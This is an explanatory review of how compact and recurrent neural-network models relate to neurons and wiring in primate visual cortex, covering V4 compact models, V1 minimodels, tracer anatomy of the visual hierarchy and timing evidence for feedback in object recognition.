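The compact models that Cowley and colleagues published in February 2026 are about 5,000 times smaller than the V4 model they came from. The team had to build the large model first. In the study's 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* by Cowley, Stan and colleagues, a small network trained directly on the recordings explained only 11% of the repeatable variance because it overfitted the 2,000 or so images in a typical session.

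The large model passes an image through ResNet-50, with its weights fixed, and feeds the features from a middle layer to 25 smaller networks. These networks start from different random weights and overfit in different ways, so averaging their predictions cancels much of the error. The training data came from 44 sessions with three macaques, with about 50 V4 neurons recorded in each session. For many sessions, the researchers trained the model on all earlier sessions, ran 500,000 photographs through it, and showed the monkeys those on which the 25 networks disagreed most. They tested the model only on randomly chosen photographs from separate sessions. For the typical neuron, it explained 60% of the repeatable variance, compared with 45% for ResNet-50 with a linear readout.

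They then compressed the model in two steps. First, in distillation, the large model predicted each neuron's responses to 12 million photographs, and a network with five layers of 100 filters learned to reproduce those predictions. Then, in pruning, they removed the filters that contributed least and retrained the rest. The typical compact model had 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 in the large one, and still explained 55% of the variance. It had about 10,000 adjustable numbers, few enough to send in an email, as Cowley told NPR.

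The team also tested the compact models on 78 neurons in two monkeys. The photographs with the highest predicted responses excited the neurons about 2.4 times as strongly as random photographs did. Synthetic images designed to excite the models did about as well, although the models had predicted that they would do better. The researchers also altered photographs to raise or lower a model's response, changing them by at most about 4% of the pixel range so that they looked almost the same. Compared with the originals, the neurons fired 84% more to images altered to raise the response and 33% less to images altered to lower it. However, the electrodes may not have picked up the same cells in every session, so the team paired each neuron with the compact model that best predicted its responses to the other images. The tests may therefore include neurons that only resemble the ones the models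 learned from.

### How one model detects dots

The compact models keep many filters in their first three layers, and in almost all of them the number drops sharply at the fourth. Cowley and colleagues call this the consolidation step. To test whether neurons could share the early filters, they trained a network whose first three layers served all the neurons. Ten filters per layer were enough to beat ResNet-50, and performance levelled off at around 50 filters per layer. V4 neurons therefore seem to differ mainly in how they combine a shared set of simple features.

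One of the models responds most to three or four small dots, though it contains no dot-shaped filter with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround. The researchers switched off filters to find which ones made the model prefer small dots to large ones. Switching off one particular filter in the fourth layer removed the preference, while switching off any single filter in the third layer had much less effect. They could switch off 40 of the 54 third-layer filters together with little effect, and the preference depended on about ten of the other 14.

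Of the six most important filters, four respond to the curved corners of a dot and excite the next stage, and two respond to long edges and inhibit it. The model adds up their outputs at each position in the image and replaces negative totals with zero. With a small dot, the four corner signals fall on the same spot and add up. With a large dot they fall in different places, and the dot's long edges bring in the inhibition. These invented numbers for the best position show how it works:

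| Dot | Corner signals | Edge signals | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Small | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 | −1 | 7 |
| Large | 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 | −3 | 0 |

The fourth-layer filter then has its largest weights around its rim, so the model responds more strongly to several dots spaced apart. This account is complete enough for a person to predict the model's response to a new arrangement of dots.

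### Two layers for V1

Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, started with a four-layer CNN and removed parts for as long as it kept predicting well. They recorded 29,608 V1 neurons in six mice, showed each mouse between 32,000 and 53,000 images, and analysed the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably. Networks with one, two, three and four layers explained 0.61, 0.71, 0.73 and 0.73 of the explainable variance, while a linear-nonlinear model explained 0.31. An older CNN design needed more layers to do well on the same data and never exceeded 0.68, mainly because each neuron's readout sampled a single point, while Du and colleagues' readout summed over a patch of the image. In an existing dataset of 166 monkey V1 neurons, two-layer and four-layer networks both explained 0.56 of the explainable variance.

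The first layer needed only 16 filters, which resemble edge and spot detectors. The second needed about 320 when one network predicted the whole population. Du and colleagues suspected that each neuron used only a few of these, so they gave every neuron its own second layer and added a penalty that pushed unneeded weights to zero. These "minimodels" kept the accuracy of the larger network with an average of 32 second-layer feature maps per neuron in mice and 7 in monkeys. The monkey dataset had only 7,250 images, which may explain part of the difference. Fitting thousands of neurons together gave almost no advantage over fitting them one at a time, whereas adding images helped a lot.

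The team then used the minimodels to study invariance, a neuron's ability to respond similarly to different examples of the same thing. They cropped 350 images from each of 16 photographs of textures and measured how far a response depended on the texture rather than the crop. Invariance changed little across the minimodels' two layers and rose mainly at the readout, whereas the usual view is that it builds up gradually through the visual system. It was higher in neurons that pooled over a wider area or combined more dissimilar features. Du and colleagues predict that the inputs to a V1 neuron have very little texture invariance and that the neuron creates it by combining them. Experimenters could test this with proteins that glow when the signalling chemical glutamate reaches a cell.

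The prediction is good because it could easily fail. V1 has several layers of cells, and a two-layer model has to combine whatever those cells do together into its final sum, so the readout may stand for several steps in the animal. The mouse results also include only the 3,920 neurons that the minimodels predicted best.

### Descriptions in words

A sentence can also serve as a model of a neuron if it predicts which pictures will excite the cell. Lad and colleagues had a language model write such descriptions for V1 and V4 neurons in monkeys, then generated pictures from them and tested the pictures on a functional digital twin. One V4 neuron preferred glossy, round, eye-like shapes with a bright highlight. For V1, the method found preferences for oriented edges and fine or coarse stripes without being told to look for them. Physiologists had established these preferences decades ago, so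 the V1 result is a successful check on the method.

Because language models are poor at specifying a feature's position and size, the researchers rotated, scaled and shifted each picture to get the strongest predicted response. This alone could make a description look good, so they did the same to random photographs. On the twin, the random photographs drove no V4 neuron past the 99th percentile of its responses to natural images, while pictures based on the descriptions did so for 84.4% of neurons. The evidence was weaker for suppression in V1, where random photographs worked for 23.5% of neurons and pictures based on the descriptions for 56.6%.

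The descriptions cover only neurons that the twin predicted fairly well, which were 84% of the recorded V1 neurons but 52% of those in V4. Lad and colleagues also note that the captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin were all trained on pictures like those in ImageNet, which also supplied the test photographs. Because of this overlap, the parts of the method may agree with one another more closely than with the monkey's actual neurons. They respond that random photographs did much worse on the same twin, but accept that the descriptions may not hold for other kinds of pictures. They add that similar twins have predicted responses in live animals.

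The compact dot detector is a better candidate for a mechanism than a description in words because it specifies the steps that produce the preference. However, the steps in the model may differ from those in the neuron.

### The same function from different circuits

Suppose that a real V4 cell behaves exactly like the dot detector. In one possible circuit, four separate cells each send it one corner signal. In another, two cells each add up a pair of corner signals and pass on the total. If inhibition is the same, both circuits compute

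max(0, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ − e),

where c₁ to c₄ are the corner signals and e is the inhibition from edges. They respond identically to every image, so no amount of recording from the V4 cell alone could distinguish them. An experimenter who silenced one of the cells carrying corner signals would see the response to a small dot fall from 7 to 5 in the first circuit and to 3 in the second.

The size of a compact model depends partly on the compression procedure. Cowley and colleagues pruned from the last layer back to the first, and when they reversed the order the models kept about 100 more filters. They also trained each compact model on the large model's predictions instead of the neuron's own responses, so it could reproduce mistakes from the large model and from the ResNet-50 it was built on. The tests on living neurons support the models' predictions about which images the cells prefer,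 but they do not test the intermediate steps.

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, studied a simulated zebrafish larva, so they could check their models' wiring directly. They modelled 36 units of the circuit that turns movement seen by the eyes into swimming. A language model wrote and revised code for candidate models, and the search favoured those that predicted activity best. The best model's error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods, but it did badly on a movement pattern that was not in its training data. It also missed most of the connections from one brain area to the next and compensated with connections inside the second area that did not exist in the simulated fish.

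The researchers then gave the search a list of which connections existed, but not their strengths. The best model recovered the correct pattern of excitation and inhibition, its error in connectivity was more than 30 times smaller, and it performed far better on the new movement. The comparison with compact models isn't exact, because the faulty model was large and hard to interpret, and the simulation had none of the noise and missing data of real recordings. But the result suggests that anatomical information can contribute something that better prediction does not.

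Cowley and colleagues offer a "testable circuit hypothesis", in which dot-selective V4 neurons receive excitation from cells that prefer corners and inhibition from cells that prefer long edges. They also predict that the same V1 and V2 neurons feed many different V4 neurons. Anatomical tracing and experiments that silence particular cells could test both ideas. In Pecchia's *Small models, big insights into vision*, Matthew Smith, one of the senior researchers, likewise says that small models help to develop hypotheses for the laboratory. The compact models have no lateral or feedback connections, but Cowley and colleagues argue in the preprint that these would be easy to add because the large model can supply almost unlimited training data.

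### From one neuron to an area

Even with an understandable model of every neuron in V4, we would still need a general account of why the neurons differ and what they achieve together. Du and colleagues found no apparent clusters in the second-layer weights or activity of their minimodels, so thousands of neurons do not reduce to a few types. Two-layer networks trained to recognise textures or objects also needed few filters in the first layer and many in the second. The best of these reached 39% accuracy on small versions of ImageNet pictures, close to the 43% of a five-layer network. The variety of neurons in V1 may therefore exist because many visual tasks draw on a wide range of features.

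Small errors in single-neuron models can add up to a wrong picture of the population. Physiologists often describe a V1 neuron with a smooth curve that peaks at its preferred tilt. If every neuron had such a curve, the population's responses would vary along only a few dimensions, but recordings show many. *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery* used language models to evolve short programs that fit individual neurons better. The resulting equation has a sharp peak, and it reproduced the population's many dimensions although this was not a goal of the search. The paper also proves that a population code with many dimensions for a simple stimulus requires peaks that are not smooth. So a readable single-neuron model can help explain a population, but only if it captures the details that shape the population's responses, and a good fit to each neuron may not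 reveal which details those are.

Verbal descriptions also preserve some of these relations. Lad and colleagues measured how similar neurons were in their activity and in their descriptions, and the two sets of similarities correlated at 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1. Vision-network features of the images that most strongly activated each neuron gave higher correlations, 0.52 in V4 and 0.62 in V1, so the descriptions lost a good part of the population's structure.

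Another option is to model the surface of V4 directly. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) uses a compact network, also made by distillation, to predict activity across V4 in patches 90 micrometres wide. This gives a map of which features different parts of V4 prefer, but each patch pools the activity of many cells, so the map doesn't show what individual neurons prefer.

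All of these V4 models also work with still images. Mitya Chklovskii of the Flatiron Institute, who was not involved in Cowley's study, told NPR that biological brains learn to recognise a friend's face by seeing it at different times and places, as in a video. Cowley's team is now extending its models to sequences of images, according to Pecchia. Models of neurons that track movement may need a memory of earlier frames, which would make them harder to keep small.

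## Primate visual connections compared with model architectures

A compact model can reproduce a V4 neuron's responses without matching the neuron's actual circuit, so evidence about wiring has to come from anatomy. Anatomists inject a tracer, a substance that travels along nerve fibres. Some tracers move from a cell's body to the ends of its fibres and show where an area sends its signals. Retrograde tracers move the other way and label the cells that send signals to the injected spot. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from macaques because researchers have to kill the animal after a week or two to slice its brain and count the labelled cells.

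Anatomists and engineers use the word "layer" for different things. The cortex is a sheet about two millimetres thick, and each visual area has its own six layers of cells between the surface and the white matter. A layer in a network is a whole stage of processing.

### Thirty-two areas and 305 pathways

Felleman and Van Essen (1991), in *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex*, compiled the tracer results available at the time. They counted 25 macaque areas that are mainly or wholly visual and seven more with strong visual input. A simple chain of these 32 areas would need 31 one-way pathways, while linking every area to every other in both directions would need 992. Anatomists had reported 305 of the 992, or 31%, but had tested only about 680, so the true share was probably nearer 45%.

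Most connected areas are linked in both directions. The 305 pathways included 121 two-way pairs, and for 58 of the remaining 63 pathways, nobody had properly looked for a return connection. V1 had 16 connections with nine other areas. V4 had 39 connections with 21 areas, about two thirds of the known areas.

Felleman and Van Essen ranked visual areas by the cortical layers where the fibres between them start and end. Feedforward fibres end mostly in layer 4 and often start from cells above it. Feedback fibres end outside layer 4 and often start from cells below it. Fibres between areas of equal rank end about equally at all depths. Many pathways start from both upper and deep cells, and for these they used the endings alone. They placed each area above every area that sends it feedforward fibres, starting with V1 at the bottom.

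The result has ten levels, with V1 on level 1, V2 on level 2, V4 on level 5, and the subdivisions of IT on levels 7 to 9. Many levels hold several areas. For example, V4 shares its level with five others, including MT, an area that responds strongly to motion.

About a tenth of the pathways and relationships did not fit this scheme cleanly. The order is also less certain than the diagram suggests. A later analysis of the same data found about 150,000 orderings that fit equally well, as Markov, Vezoli and colleagues (2013) recount in *Anatomy of hierarchy*. V1 and V2 stay near the bottom in all of them, but the positions of many higher areas vary considerably.

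### Strong short links and weak long ones

The 1991 database recorded whether a pathway existed but not how strong it was. Markov, Vezoli and colleagues injected retrograde tracers into 11 visual and frontal areas and counted the labelled cells. A source area's share of all the labelled cells in the hemisphere gives the strength of its pathway, and the proportion of its labelled cells in the upper cortical layers indicates its rank. After injections into MT, 89% of the labelled cells in V1 were in the upper layers, compared with 62% in V4, so V1 ranks well below MT and V4 only slightly below it. The measure is inexact, since V2 scored 94%, higher than V1, even though V2 is the higher area. The statistical uncertainty in an area's position was one to two levels in either direction on a ten-level scale.

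Among 339 pathways, feedback pathways were twice as common as feedforward ones. The two kinds had about the same total strength, so feedforward pathways were stronger on average. Nearly 80% of the cells projecting less than 10 millimetres belonged to feedforward pathways, while about 60% of those projecting further belonged to feedback pathways. Feedback from the deep cortical layers is diffuse. In V2, V3 and MT, the deep-layer cells projecting to one spot in V1 were spread over an area 12 times as large, on average, as that of the upper-layer cells projecting to the same spot.

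V2 sends feedforward fibres to V4 and feedback fibres to V1, but fewer than 1% of the labelled cells in V2 projected to both, so the two pathways use largely separate cells. A model that uses the same units for both directions simplifies this anatomy.

Most cortical connections are within areas, not between them. *Weight consistency specifies regularities of macaque cortical networks* (2011) reports the sources of the input to eight injected areas. About 80% of the labelled cells were in the injected area itself, 15% in neighbouring areas, 3% in distant cortical areas and 1.3% below the cortex. Even so, Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues (2013), in *Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures*, found that 66% of the possible pathways between 29 areas from across the whole cortex existed, double the figure reported in 1991 for the visual areas. Many of these pathways are extremely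 sparse, and leaving out those with fewer than ten labelled cells per injection lowers the figure to 53%.

The cortex is therefore densely connected if we count pathways, but mostly local if we count cells. Which description suits a model depends on what the weak pathways do, and we can't determine that from cell counts. V1's input from the eye is a good example of this limitation.

### How little of V1's input comes from the eye

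The LGN relays signals from the retina to V1 through surprisingly few cells. *Contrast response in a comprehensive network model of macaque V1* estimates the number for the magnocellular pathway, which carries fast, coarse signals. At five degrees from the centre of gaze, the retina has about 140 magnocellular output cells per square degree of the scene. A hypercolumn, a patch of V1 half a millimetre square, covers about a quarter of a degree in each direction, or 1/16 of a square degree. The patch therefore gets input from roughly nine of these cells (140 / 16). A similar calculation from LGN data gives ten.

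*A data-informed mean-field approach to mapping of cortical parameter landscapes* assumes about 4,000 neurons per hypercolumn in the part of cortical layer 4 where LGN fibres end. That is about 400 cortical neurons for each LGN cell.

Each LGN cell makes many synapses, so the LGN's share of the input to V1 is larger than its share of the labelled cells. According to three-dimensional microscopy, the LGN supplies about 20% of the excitatory input to the receiving layer in the parvocellular pathway, which carries fine detail and colour, and about 15% in the magnocellular pathway. The parvocellular figure is around three times the earlier estimate. Most of the input comes from the cortex, but V1 depends on the LGN for nearly all its visual responses, so the LGN can matter a great deal even though it contains only a few per cent of the labelled cells.

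A unit in a deep network can have as many inputs as a neuron. Published averages for V1 range from 2,300 to 5,600 synapses per neuron, and *Multi-scale account of the network structure of macaque visual cortex* adopts 3,950. In the later layers of VGG-16, a plain CNN from 2014, each unit applies a 3 × 3 filter to 512 feature maps, so it has 4,608 inputs, all from the previous layer. Most inputs to V1 neurons come from within V1, through lateral connections at several depths. Feedback from other areas arrives mainly outside layer 4, according to *Laminar functional magnetic resonance imaging in vision research*.

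### Shortcuts, other streams and loops

Signals often skip levels. V1 projects directly to areas on each of the next four levels, and a pathway in the 1991 hierarchy crosses 1.8 levels on average. At that rate, a signal would pass through five or six stages from bottom to top. The fastest routes are much shorter. A signal can get from V1 to area 46 in the frontal lobe, on level 10, with MT as the only relay. V1 also projects directly to V4, but this pathway is weak and doesn't always appear.

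A minority of LGN cells bypass V1 and project straight to later visual areas. These fibres may help to explain blindsight, the ability of some people with damage to V1 to respond to things they say they cannot see. Anatomists had assumed that only V1 sends feedback to the LGN, but *Parallel Streams of Direct Corticogeniculate Feedback from Mid-level Extrastriate Cortex* (2024) traced cells that also do so in V4, MT and MST, another motion area. A diagram in which feedback passes down one step at a time is therefore wrong even at the bottom of the hierarchy.

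The ventral stream is one of several visual pathways. The dorsal stream runs through areas such as MT to the parietal lobe and handles motion, position and the guidance of action. In 2021 David Pitcher and Leslie Ungerleider proposed a third, lateral stream, specialised for moving faces and bodies, which runs from V1 through MT into the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the temporal lobe. The streams exchange signals at several points. For example, V4 connects with MT, parietal areas and the frontal eye field, which helps to control eye movements.

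Other routes between cortical areas pass through the pulvinar, a large nucleus in the thalamus. It receives fibres from layer 5 of many visual areas, and its own fibres end mostly in layers 3 and 4 of areas beyond V1, much as feedforward fibres from other cortical areas do. The best evidence on what this route carries comes from mice. *Visual intracortical and transthalamic pathways carry distinct information to cortical areas* examined cells in the mouse's counterpart of the pulvinar that project to two higher visual areas. Their input from cortical layer 5, which probably drives them, came mostly from V1 and not from the areas they project to. V1 therefore reaches these areas both directly and through the thalamus.

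*How deep is the brain?* (2023), by Mototaka Suzuki, Cyriel Pennartz and Jaan Aru, proposes the shallow brain hypothesis, based on the observation that every cortical area, high or low, exchanges signals directly with subcortical structures. According to the hypothesis, the cortical hierarchy works together with a massively parallel process only a few steps deep, to which the thalamus and other subcortical structures contribute. For instance, V1 can influence eye movements through the superior colliculus in the midbrain without any signal reaching IT, whereas a standard network can produce a decision only at its last layer.

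The anatomical premise is well supported, since Felleman and Van Essen also noted that all the visual areas have extensive subcortical connections. The functional claim is harder to judge. Around 1990, Pascal Girard, Jean Bullier and colleagues temporarily silenced V1 in macaques by cooling it. Almost all the neurons they recorded in V2 and V4 stopped responding to images, while many in MT kept responding. This seems to favour a deep hierarchy in the ventral stream, but if the pulvinar also depends on V1 for its driving input, cooling V1 cuts both the cortical and the pulvinar routes. Silencing the pulvinar while V1 still works, and recording from V4 and IT during recognition, would test the hypothesis better.

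### Three networks beside the cortex

The table compares the macaque's visual cortex with VGG-16, the residual network ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer with 16 × 16-pixel patches.

| Item | Macaque visual cortex | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | About 10 levels, each area with six cortical layers | 16 layers in a row | 50 layers, 48 of them in 16 blocks | 12 blocks |
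| Bypasses | Many, with their own fibres and strengths | None | Around every block | Two in every block |
| Weight sharing across the image | No known mechanism | Yes, in the 13 convolutional layers | Yes | Yes, across patches |
| Direct links between distant parts of the image | Few in early areas | None in early layers | None in early layers | All 196 patches, in every block |
| Excitatory and inhibitory cells | Separate; 20–25% inhibitory in models of V1's input layer | Not separate | Not separate | Not separate |
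| Lateral connections | Most of the input to an area | None | None | None that loop |
| Feedback connections | More pathways than feedforward | None | None | None |
| Sampling of the scene | Densest at the centre of gaze | Even | Even | Even |

ResNet-50 has far more layers than the cortex has levels, which raises a timing problem. IT neurons start to respond about 100 milliseconds after an image appears. If each layer corresponded to one step from cell to cell, at 5 milliseconds per step, 50 layers would take 250 milliseconds. The five or six areas on a typical route, with two or three steps in each, add up to 10 to 18 steps, which is closer to the 16 layers of VGG-16.

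The shortcuts in a residual network reduce the problem. Each block adds its result to its input, so it outputs x + F(x), where F stands for the block's own layers. After two blocks the output is

x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x)).

A signal can therefore pass through both blocks, either one or neither. With 16 blocks there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 routes, and the average route passes through eight blocks. In 2016 Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio noted that if all the blocks had the same weights, the stack would be equivalent to one recurrent block running for several time steps. The 50 layers might then represent a few areas working repeatedly. But the blocks of an ordinary ResNet-50 have different weights, so it doesn't fit this description.

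Cortical bypasses also differ from residual shortcuts. Most residual shortcuts copy each unit's value unchanged to the matching unit in a later layer. A cortical bypass has its own fibres, which have their own connection strengths and end in particular cortical layers.

A network can roughly match the connection density of the primate visual cortex without having similar wiring. In DenseNet-169, the network with the highest score in the first version of Brain-Score, every layer within a block sends its output directly to all the later ones. Each of the two largest blocks has 32 layers and 496 of the 992 possible one-way links, or 50%. Felleman and Van Essen's estimates for 32 visual areas ranged from 31% to nearly 50%. But all the links in DenseNet run forwards, while most cortical links have a partner running back.

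Attention between all patches is the hardest feature to find in early visual cortex. A 224 × 224-pixel image has 196 patches, so each of a block's 12 attention heads calculates 196² = 38,416 weights per image. Lateral fibres in V1 run for a few millimetres. At five degrees from the centre of gaze, one degree of the scene covers about two millimetres of V1, so a four-millimetre fibre spans about two degrees. Signals from further away could arrive through feedback, since higher areas have larger receptive fields and the deep-layer feedback to V1 is diffuse. In that case, one attention block would correspond to signals travelling up the visual hierarchy and back.

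Units in all three networks can excite some targets and inhibit others, but a cortical neuron generally does one or the other. Markov, Vezoli and colleagues filled with dye 46 V2 cells that project to other areas, and all were pyramidal cells, which are excitatory. Cowley and colleagues proposed a circuit for dot-selective V4 neurons in which cells that prefer long edges supply the inhibition. If those cells are in V2, they probably inhibit the dot-selective neurons indirectly, by exciting local inhibitory cells in V4. An experimenter testing the proposal should look for these inhibitory cells.

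### What modellers can leave out

Modellers admit that their networks simplify the brain. In *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024) ask that brain models be consistent with neurobiology, "albeit abstracting from many of the details of biological implementation". Whether leaving out a detail is an abstraction or an error depends on what the modeller claims about the network.

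The missing split between excitatory and inhibitory cells is probably harmless for most purposes. Suppose a unit has both positive and negative weights. We can give it an inhibitory partner that collects everything with a negative weight, E = |w₁|x₁ + |w₂|x₂ + …, and then subtracts it:

max(0, P − E),

where P is the sum of the positive inputs. As long as the incoming activities are zero or above, the output is identical to the original unit's. The rewritten network would need an extra step for inhibition and would have one inhibitory cell for every excitatory one, compared with about one in four or five in V1, unless units shared partners. So the split doesn't change what the network computes, but it matters to anyone who claims that a unit stands for a neuron.

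Weight sharing is a problem for the claim that the brain learns as the network does, because each neuron would have to copy weight changes made elsewhere in the cortex. It is harmless if the claim concerns only the features found in the adult cortex, since V1 has cells with similar preferences at every position, which is roughly what a shared filter produces.

Sampling in primate vision varies a lot even within the central ten degrees. This weakens the usual defence of models that sample the image evenly, which is that they address core object recognition and so need to cover only those ten degrees. In macaque V1, the length of cortex devoted to one degree of the scene is commonly approximated as 12 / (E + 0.75) millimetres, where E is the distance in degrees from the centre of gaze. This gives 16 millimetres at the centre and about 2 at the edge of the ten-degree field, an eightfold difference.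 A network that treats all positions alike may therefore predict neurons near the centre well for reasons that don't apply at the edge. Researchers could check this by scoring neurons separately by receptive field position.

Leaving out the dorsal and lateral streams is reasonable in a model of how primates recognise still objects, but not in one that claims to represent the whole visual cortex. The largest omission by any count is the lack of lateral and feedback connections. Modellers usually justify it by arguing that a brief glance leaves little time for these connections to act. Whether that is true is a question about behaviour and timing, which anatomy can't answer.

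Saying that a network's fourth layer "is V4" is a different matter, because it is a claim about wiring. V4 exchanges signals with about 21 areas and has six cortical layers of its own, so it doesn't get its input from one earlier area, process it in a single step and pass it on to one later area, as the claim implies. Its place in the hierarchy isn't simply fourth or fifth either, since Markov, Vezoli and colleagues put part of the frontal eye field on the same level.

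If one layer of ResNet-50 corresponds to V2 and another, ten layers later, corresponds to V4, the layers in between must also correspond to something, but anatomists know of no set of areas that could fill the gap. The modeller can assign those layers to steps within V2 and V4, but then has to say which steps, and whether the recorded neurons belong to them. Kar and DiCarlo describe the leading models as anatomically referenced, but this is true only if such assignments are explicit. CORnet-S comes closer, because its builders assigned its four blocks to V1, V2, V4 and IT from the start.

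The order of the areas is the best-supported part of the claim. In *Anatomy of hierarchy*, cell counts gave consistent rankings for V1, V2, V4 and the temporal areas, but much poorer ones for the frontal areas. A network's layers can therefore follow the same order as the ventral stream, even though the number of steps and the connections between them differ. Saying that a layer comes at about the same point in the sequence as V4 is consistent with all the anatomy.

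Anatomical measurements provide targets for anyone who wants to make the stronger claim. For example, a model's V4 stage could draw about four fifths of its input from itself, take its strongest outside input from nearby areas, and keep separate units for feedforward and feedback signals. Some groups already base models on anatomy, including the simulations that supplied the V1 figures above, but they design these models to reproduce neural activity, not to recognise objects.

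## What lateral and feedback connections add to models

Modellers can leave out lateral and feedback connections if they do little during the brief glance used for core object recognition. Recordings that track brain activity over time can test this.

### Little time for a loop

*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) notes that people and macaques recognise objects accurately in images shown for less than 100 milliseconds, and that in natural viewing the eyes jump to a new place every 200 to 250 milliseconds. The visual system therefore has to do most of its processing of an image within one fixation. *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical* (Kar, Kubilius and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that successive stages of the ventral stream are 10 to 15 milliseconds apart. In the study's recordings, a classifier could identify the object in an easy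 image from IT activity about 115 milliseconds after the image appeared, which was about 25 milliseconds after IT began to respond. A signal needs 20 to 30 milliseconds to travel from IT to V4 and back, so there was time for one round trip at most.

*Beyond core object recognition* (2019) also describes core recognition as largely solved in a single forward sweep. On this view, recurrent connections only adjust the sweep, for instance by directing attention or scaling a neuron's response according to the activity around it.

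The timing argument is weaker against short loops. According to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (2014), feedback can affect the area immediately below in as little as 10 milliseconds. The argument also relies on easily recognised images, and occluded or degraded objects may need more processing.

### Images that IT solves late

Kar and colleagues set out to disprove the feedforward account. They showed 1,320 images of ten kinds of object to 88 people and two macaques, for 100 milliseconds each, and asked which of two objects had appeared. AlexNet did the same task. They then picked out 266 "challenge" images, on which the monkeys clearly beat AlexNet, and 149 "control" images, on which the monkeys and the network did about equally well.

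While the monkeys worked, the team recorded from 424 sites in IT. They trained a classifier on each 10-millisecond slice of activity and noted when its accuracy on an image first reached the monkeys' accuracy. This "object solution time" had a median of 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images. The neurons started to respond to both kinds at almost the same time, so a later start does not explain the delay. The delay was still 24 milliseconds after the team had equalised contrast and other simple image properties, and it also appeared in two monkeys that had never learned the task.

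No single property, such as occlusion or clutter, predicted the solution time as well as the gap between the monkeys and AlexNet. Masking, in which a scrambled pattern replaces the image after a short time, gave a similar result. It should interrupt loops more than the forward sweep, and it reduced the monkeys' accuracy more on challenge images than on controls. The difference disappeared once they saw the image for 267 milliseconds.

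AlexNet also predicted IT responses less well over time, explaining 44% of the explainable variance between 90 and 110 milliseconds but less than 20% later, when the solutions to many challenge images emerged. Networks with more than twenty layers predicted the late responses about six percentage points better than eight-layer networks, and an early version of the recurrent CORnet also outperformed the eight-layer networks.

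However, a late solution in IT does not prove that a loop is involved. Signals reach IT by routes of different lengths, some through the thalamus, so a purely feedforward system could deliver some information late. Noisy neurons might also need longer to build up evidence about a hard image.

Stronger evidence comes from a 2021 experiment by Kar and DiCarlo, which Neuroscience News' *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates* describes. They temporarily inactivated monkeys' ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a frontal-lobe area that exchanges signals with IT. IT activity then became less informative specifically for images that IT solves late, and the monkeys' recognition of those images suffered most. A feedforward account can't easily explain why IT's late activity depends on an area downstream of it.

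### Following the human brain over time

Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, looked for signs of recurrent processing in the human brain. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond, to record from 15 volunteers viewing 92 images. For three groups of areas along the ventral stream, they built a dissimilarity matrix at each moment, as in RSA, and tracked how it changed.

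The distinction between living and non-living things peaked after about 160 milliseconds in the highest group of areas, which includes IT, and after about 260 milliseconds in the middle group. A single forward sweep should produce the opposite order. The team also used Granger causality, which tests whether one area's past activity helps to predict another's present activity. Influence from lower to higher areas appeared after about 70 milliseconds, and influence in the other direction peaked after 110 milliseconds or more.

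They then trained networks to reproduce these changing matrices. Since an ordinary feedforward network gives one fixed response to a still image, they let each unit in the feedforward models feed back onto itself so its activity could build up. They also enlarged the filters to give these models about as many weights as the recurrent ones. All the networks learned from 141,000 other images of the same categories. The table shows how closely the time course of the average distance between the 92 test images matched held-out brain data.

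| Areas | Feedforward with build-up | Lateral and feedback connections |
|---|---|---|
| V1 to V3 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Middle group | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Highest group, including IT | 0.47 | 0.97 |

The recurrent networks also matched the full matrices and predicted fMRI data from the same people better than the others did. They classified 73.9% of test images correctly, compared with about 64% for the others. The feedforward models could also accumulate evidence, so slow accumulation alone doesn't explain the difference.

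The correlations in the table are less impressive than they look, because each concerns a single curve, which is much easier to match than a whole matrix. Signals from neighbouring areas are also hard to separate with MEG. Because the networks learned from brain data, the experiment shows that recurrent connections help a network acquire the brain's dynamics, but not that a recurrent network trained only to recognise objects would develop them.

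Two further studies suggest where in the brain recurrent connections act. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* (2018) reports that when people saw images more briefly, the first wave of activity peaked earlier but information about the object's category emerged later. The study traced the recurrent activity to early visual cortex. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) combined electrical recordings from 31 people with fMRI from 27. Recurrent activity changed representations first in early visual cortex and then in the lateral occipital complex, an object-selective region, where it shifted them towards more complex features.

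### Unrolling a recurrent network

Deeper feedforward networks predict IT's late responses better than shallow ones, which suggests that extra layers can do some of the work of loops. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, explain why. Suppose that a layer receives an image x through the weights W and its own previous activity through the weights U. Over three steps its activity is

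h₁ = f(Wx), h₂ = f(Wx + Uh₁), h₃ = f(Wx + Uh₂),

where f is the cut at zero. We can also read these equations as a feedforward network with three layers, in which each layer receives the image and the second and third use the same weights U. Rewriting a network in this way is called unrolling, and it works for any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps.

A unit that receives a constant input of 4 and inhibits itself at half strength (W = 1, U = −0.5) has an activity of 4, then 4 − 2 = 2, then 4 − 1 = 3. Three separate units in a chain, each receiving the same input and using the same weights, would also produce 4, 2 and 3. The two systems give the same final answer for every input, so testing those answers could not tell them apart. Electrode recordings could, because they would show either one cell whose activity changes over time or three cells that are each active at a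 different stage.

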